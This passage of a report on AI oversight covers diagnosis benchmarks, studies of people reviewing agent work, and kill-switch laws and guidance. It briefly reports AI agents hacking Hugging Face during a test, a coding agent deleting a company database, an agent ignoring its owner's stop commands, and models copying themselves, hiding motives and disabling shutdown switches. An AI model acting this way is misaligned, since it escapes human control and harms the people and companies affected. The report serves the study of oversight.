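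An AI agent's state includes what it intends to do next. Nash says that to work well with people, automation should make its status and intentions obvious to them and let them direct it. A notice that Kiro was about to delete an environment would have met the requirement about intentions, provided somebody read it.

### Actions that people can undo

Engineers can also make actions reversible. With delayed deletion, a database hides the deleted records for a set period before it erases them.

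The period has to be longer than the time people take to notice. In this invented example, that time is lognormal with a median of one day and a sigma of 1.5.

| Database keeps deleted records for | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% |
| 1 day | 50% |
| 7 days | 10% |
| 30 days | 1% |

OpenAI identified its role in the Hugging Face intrusion after nine days. A week would be too short for a mistake that takes that long to discover.

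Teams can notice a mistake sooner by disabling something before they delete it. If they cut off access to a database and wait, any program that still needs it will fail at once, and its users will complain while the data still exists.

Delayed deletion forces companies to store data they no longer want, some of which they may have a legal duty to erase. Restoring an old copy can also discard newer records. Some actions cannot be undone. Mizuho could not cancel its mistaken share sale in 2005, and nobody can recall a payment that a thief has already spent. The best alternative is to hold such actions for a few minutes before they take effect, which also delays the legitimate ones.

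### Practising the response

Mace argues that a mitigation nobody uses will not work. Unfamiliar tools are dangerous even when skilled people use them, and backups that nobody has ever restored may be useless. Regular use also reveals side effects that engineers could not have predicted.

Drills have to resemble the real event. Google learned from a Calendar outage that extensive testing does not help if the tests do not follow the same path as real use. Facebook's drills had a similar gap, since none covered the loss of its entire backbone network.

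The benefit of drills is hard to measure. The THERP handbook's error range for the first 30 minutes allows a hundredfold difference in the probability of failure between an unpractised event and a familiar one, but that range rests largely on expert judgement. Practice may also make people more willing to halt a system, as it seems to have done at the FAA's Command Center.

### Whether AI can supply the diagnosis

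Diagnosis took more than two hours at Cloudflare and about 14 at Rogers. An AI system that could diagnose such failures in a minute would remove most of that delay. Researchers test language models on this task by giving them the records of a failure and asking them to name the cause.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* contains 335 failures from three companies' software systems and more than 68 gigabytes of logs, measurements and records of individual requests. Each question covers a 30-minute window and asks for one or more of the faulty component, the reason it failed and the time the failure started. An answer counts only if every requested item is right, with the time correct to within a minute. An agent using the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score at launch in January 2025, 11.34 per cent.

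According to Gopal and Krishnan's *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), a system called RCAFlow had the best published results by July 2026, scoring between 34 and 47 per cent on the three companies' systems and about 39 per cent overall. When its developers removed its written rules for recognising faults, the overall score fell to about 12 per cent, close to the launch score. Much of the gain therefore came from knowledge of particular systems that people had written down. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9 per cent.

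Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) has 59 tasks based on snapshots of failures in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. A model scores zero on a task if it misses any root cause, and loses marks for naming things that were not causes. The best score at launch in May 2026 was 47 per cent. Longer investigations did not help, as one model averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46 per cent, while another averaged 83 turns and scored 30 per cent. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

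AIOpsLab, another Microsoft project, runs live services and injects faults into them, so agents also have to repair what they find.

Models do much better on RCAtlas, a set of 90 cases selected from eight public collections (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the right component first in 87.0 per cent of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 86.7 per cent, and the best statistical method in 38.9 per cent. One version using Sol took 45 seconds per case and was right 85.6 per cent of the time.

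| Benchmark | What counts as right | Best at launch | Latest best in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Every requested item: component, reason, time | 11% (January 2025) | About 39% |
| ITBench-AA | All the root causes, with marks lost for extras | 47% (May) | 56% (November) |
| RCAtlas | The first answer names a faulty component | 89% (October) | 89% |

The 39 and 89 per cent scores measure different tasks, so the difference between them does not show that models improved. The RCAtlas task is more relevant to stopping harm, because an engineer who knows which component is at fault can often isolate it or roll it back without knowing why it failed.

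But its cases are cleaner than real incidents. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and rejected 194, including 56 in which they found no evidence of the fault in the data and 69 in which the period before the fault was not clean. Each remaining case comes with the time of the failure and a list of candidates. Engineers at Three Mile Island or in Ohio had neither, and their instruments were missing or misleading, which is also a problem for a model that relies on the same instruments.

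A model's reasoning may also be wrong when its answer is right. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tested on OpenRCA 2.0, a later version of the benchmark, identified a correct service 76.0 per cent of the time but followed a verified path from the fault to the symptoms only 61.5 per cent of the time. An engineer who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the reasoning behind it was sound.

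### AI help during live incidents

The largest field study is of Diviner, an AI agent that diagnoses faults in large-scale computing infrastructure. *Diviner* (2026) reports that incidents took about 52 per cent less time from detection to mitigation when engineers used it (95 per cent confidence interval 45.7 to 57.9 per cent), but engineering effort before mitigation fell by only about 15 per cent.

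The comparison was observational. Engineers chose when to use the agent, and they may have used it for incidents it handles well. Teams that adopted it may also have had more staff or better monitoring. The gap between the two figures could be because the agent mainly cuts waiting, or because the incidents differed.

Meta's DrP runs investigations that engineers have written in advance as programs. *DrP* (2025) reports that it cuts the number of steps an on-call engineer has to take to between a quarter and a twentieth of what it was, with the largest reductions in the most complex investigations. This figure does not measure how much sooner the harm stops.

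*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes how an engineer directed an AI agent through eight database incidents at a large technology company, over ten days and about 3,000 tool calls. The engineer found that the agent got stuck more often because it lacked access than because it reasoned poorly. There was no comparison group, and the engineer both ran the agent and judged it. The finding matters for safety because the obvious remedy is to give the agent wider permissions, and broad permissions were part of what went wrong at PocketOS.

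### When the fast answer is wrong

Operators act on a diagnosis, so a tool that produces a confident but wrong one in 45 seconds can lead them to take harmful action sooner. An operator who is still unsure may do nothing, which would have been safer at Three Mile Island.

In one RCAtlas case, agents made a plausible but wrong diagnosis. A service called "inventory" stopped receiving requests, so it produced no errors. Another service, "cart", depended on it and logged many failures. Several agents blamed "cart", and an engineer who trusted them might have spent the outage restarting the wrong service. Lu and colleagues examined 5,000 diagnostic runs and found the same pattern elsewhere. Agents sometimes reached the faulty service but did not read its measurements, and blamed the service that showed the symptoms. A prototype that checked the agents' evidence raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1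 percentage points.

People also act on wrong explanations when they are not rushed. O'Reilly's *Incident Response* describes how a Google developer rightly stopped a release of Google Home speaker software, which had reached 25 per cent of users, because devices were fetching data too often. A colleague linked the problem to a known bug, so the team asked for a higher traffic limit and resumed the release, which reached 50 per cent. They later learned that the known bug was not the cause.

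A practical safeguard is to match the action to the strength of the evidence. For example, a company might let an AI diagnosis trigger a small, reversible step, such as draining traffic from one server, but require a person to check the evidence before anything irreversible. How well this works depends partly on how well people check.

### Checking an agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies. In each, 12 employees of a large technology firm reviewed the work of an agent that uses a web browser.

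In the first study, participants ran the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it. Only half of the participants whose agent estimated the price noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong outputs 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a summary linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist took longest to use, about 525 seconds compared with 390 for the others. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed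 reasonable.

The third study compared two interfaces in a controlled experiment. Each participant judged eight finished tasks, four with each interface. The agent had gotten half of the eight wrong. The basic interface showed the agent's full record, including its text and screenshots. The new one added the checklist, which marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted and linked it to the evidence.

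| | Basic record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1–7) when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made 48 judgements with each interface, so the gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgements came from good answers that people had wrongly rejected with the basic record. The checklist therefore made people faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors.

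The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement could get a green tick because the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. They suggest that these ticks may have added to the misplaced confidence. The study had 12 participants, so its estimates are imprecise, and the data are compatible with no effect on speed or accuracy. Participants could also redo the task themselves in a browser, which engineers can seldom do during an outage, and this may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

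As a rough illustration, suppose an AI tool diagnoses 100 incidents and gets 13 wrong, about Sol's rate on RCAtlas. If engineers missed wrong diagnoses as often as these participants missed wrong answers, they would act on six of the 13. That may be acceptable if each action drains a server and engineers can reverse it in a minute, but much less so if the action deletes data.

### Where people still need a machine to buy time

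Generic mitigations work badly where stopping is dangerous, as it was for the pilots near Kegworth. In such cases, people need a more certain diagnosis before they act, and more time to reach it.

AI-run infrastructure could create the same difficulty. If an agent balances a power grid, switching the agent off leaves the grid without a controller. The engineers who install the agent would also have to keep a backup ready, either a simpler controller or operators who can run the grid by hand. Bainbridge's warning about lost skill applies to those operators.

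Even fast help can come too late. Sol takes 45 seconds to read a software failure. If a model could read a power grid as quickly, it would have used up most of the 57 seconds between the final rise in voltage in Spain and the first large trip. At PocketOS, a model taking 45 seconds would have finished 36 seconds after the deletion did.

A rate limit can make faster diagnosis useful. In the earlier token-bucket example, an AI tool that cut the response time from an hour to 30 minutes would reduce the worst case from 140 actions to 80. But if the tool shared servers or a login system with the failing program, it could fail at the same time, and the worst case would return to 140.

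## What laws and official guidance on AI require

Most companies choose their own safeguards, and Citigroup, Rogers and Amazon each added an important one only after a failure. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have passed or proposed requirements that people be able to stop AI systems, and security agencies have published advice on how to ensure this. As of December 2026, none of the shutdown requirements described below was in force.

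### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas and water. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
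- stay alert to the tendency to rely on its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 obliges organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Articles 14 and 26 deal with understanding and authority more directly than any other instrument here, but neither sets a time within which people must be able to intervene. A regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if nobody can act before the harm is done, but Article 14 doesn't state this explicitly. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as possible ways to make a system robust.

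These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

Agents may fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because that depends largely on the provider's intended use. A general coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not be covered, although it could delete a company's database. If an agent runs on a very capable general-purpose model, the model's provider has separate duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them.

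### Advice from security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from December 2025, is non-binding guidance on AI in the equipment that runs power stations, pipelines and water plants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart wrote it with agencies from several other countries. They advise operators to learn the particular risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, a risk Bainbridge described for automation in 1983.

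In May 2026 the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, they warned that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. They told organisations to decide in advance who can stop an agent, and not to deploy one they cannot understand or contain. The version on the Australian Signals Directorate's website also suggests alternatives to agents for repetitive work, such as dropping low-value processes.

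Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave more detailed advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow. The NCSC wants agents to run in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what they can reach. The technology news site DIGIT reports that, for higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight alongside technically enforced controls, named people responsible for each agent, and real-time monitoring.

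The NCSC also advises organisations to keep an emergency shutdown that lets them rapidly "pull the plug", according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. An opinion article in Gulf News adds that ending the agent's own process may not be enough, so the controls may also have to restrict its network access and cut its link to the infrastructure that runs the model. Such controls would probably have helped the owner of the inbox, who was sending stop commands to the agent itself, because an agent that has lost its model cannot choose another step.

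### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

The bill covers a company only if it lets others use its AI system, developing the system took more than $100 million of computing power, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would not cover a power company that used such a system only to run its own grid, but it would cover the system's supplier. The supplier's staff would then be able to shut the system down, but the people who could see the grid would work for the power company.

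Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require covered companies to be able to:

1. stop the model from processing requests
2. end users' access
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
4. shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. These include slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to weigh the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure too. This is the part of the bill best suited to AI that controls a grid, but the department could decide not to require these measures.

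The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, pursuit of goals that nobody intended, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. A company that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime.

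This power would come too late for fast failures. If an AI system lost money at Knight's average rate of $10 million a minute, the losses would pass the damage threshold after ten minutes. Three parts of the government would then have 35 minutes to learn of the failure, confer and issue an order before the loss was complete. Loss of control has no damage threshold, so officials could in principle act on it sooner, but a company would have 15 days to report it.

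It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The bill does not count events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as incidents, and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. The government could argue that the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, but OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such condition.

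The bill is H.R. 9917, and it will lapse unless the U.S. Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### The Senate bill and California's order

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced his AI Emergency Button Act in September. He said it would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, and that the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, but a single objection, from Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI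 kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had already reported that the vote had no timetable.

An advantage of leaving the decision to companies is that their engineers see trouble first and know the system best. But a company pays the full cost of a halt and may bear only part of the harm. In the earlier invented example, a halt was worthwhile above a 2 per cent chance of real trouble. A company that bore only a tenth of the loss would save money by waiting until the chance reached 20 per cent.

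California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order does not require companies to install anything. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the ideas the group had to consider, including a switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would keep checking. Newsom conceded that the term kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required some developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

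The panel recommended that developers of large systems show they can shut their models down, and that state officials be able to order a shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also reports a proposal that the state, rather than the AI companies, assign work to auditors. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign them.

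Another recommendation would cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, which could have mattered in July. OpenAI's staff took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July. If that had counted as a reportable incident, the 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 7 July, the day the hacking tests resumed and four days before the attack on Hugging Face. The 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It is uncertain whether officials would have understood the report and acted on it within four days.

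### What a stop button assumes

A stop button prevents harm only if it works and somebody notices the failure in time, knows what to stop and is free to stop it. It cannot recall what the system has already sent elsewhere.

| Failure | Noticed in time? | Knew what to stop? | Free to stop it? | Could a stop reverse the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enbridge, 2010 | Signs seen but misread | Yes | On paper | No |
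| Knight Capital, 2012 | Yes | Not at first | Probably not | No |
| Citigroup, 2022 | After about 11 minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PocketOS, 2026 | No | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Inbox, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the command failed | Unclear |

The House bill might not have given the inbox owner a working button, because it concerns what a large provider can do to its own service.

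A Gulf News article points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system, so staff have to find out whether the payment is pending or complete. A dashboard can show no activity while connected services are still working through earlier instructions. The article therefore recommends that companies agree in advance who can approve a restart as well as who can order a stop, a need illustrated by Enbridge's two restarts of its ruptured pipeline.

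It is also unclear who should control a kill switch. When AI is part of a company's software, a shutdown could disrupt critical services, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should make the decision. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, told IT Brew that a universal switch is as impractical as a global shutdown of the internet. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggested credentials that expire. An agent with an hour-long credential would lose access after an hour even if nobody had noticed a problem, but PocketOS's agent did its damage in nine seconds.

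A capable model might also resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. This is a stronger argument for putting the switch out of the model's reach than for having no switch.

### Shutdown in situations nobody tested

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents strain three assumptions behind the AI Act: that a provider can define a system's boundaries when it goes into use, that the system's risks then stay fairly stable, and that each party has a clear role. They consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems that people intend to leave alone for long periods, because agents adapt and act through other companies' tools.

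The same reasoning casts doubt on legal duties to shut down or roll back. A provider can demonstrate a safe halt only in the situations it tests. In a new situation, somebody may stop an agent halfway through moving a company's data, when no engineer has worked out what a safe state would be. Rolling back restores an earlier version of the agent but not the accounts and databases the agent has changed. The earlier version may do no better, because the situation is new to it as well.

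This is a strong objection to treating a stop function as proof of safety, but a weaker one to having a stop function, since cutting an agent's network access works in much the same way whatever the agent is doing. Supporters of a mandate can also point out that Rogers and Facebook discovered in the middle of outages that they had lost access to their own systems. A legal duty, with independent checks, would make companies find such faults beforehand. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) quotes Jason Goldman, a member of California's panel, who counts whether a model can be reliably shut down among the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

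When a failure lasts minutes or days and somebody notices it, even a late stop can prevent most of the harm, as it would have done at Knight. The case for requiring a shutdown capability is therefore good for such failures. It is weaker for failures that are very short or go unnoticed, because a company could meet every shutdown duty proposed so far and still lose its database to a failure that takes nine seconds.

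### Where the gaps are

Unlike the SEC's market access rule for brokers, none of these instruments requires an automatic check that blocks a harmful action before it leaves the system. The security agencies recommend technical limits on agents, but organisations don't have to follow this advice. The American proposals focus mostly on who can order a shutdown, and much less on how staff would know one is needed.

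| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status, December 2026 | Time | Understanding | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Law, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Stop function, with no required speed | Covered in detail | Covered by Article 26, for users of the system |
| CISA and partners, December 2025 | Nobody | Published advice | Failsafes recommended | Training and testing recommended | Human oversight recommended |
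| NCSC, August 2026 | Nobody | Interim advice | Sandboxes and technical controls recommended | Monitoring and logs recommended | Named people recommended |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Large providers, if passed | Not law | No required speed, and orders only after an incident | Reports within 15 days | Government may order a halt, but no rule on staff |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Sellers of advanced models, if passed | Not law | Kill switch, but no known speed | No known provision | Left to the companies |
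| California's order and recommendations | State agencies now, developers if legislators act | Recommendations published | Demonstrated shutdown, with no known speed | Independent checks and reports within 48 hours | State may order a halt if a company refuses |
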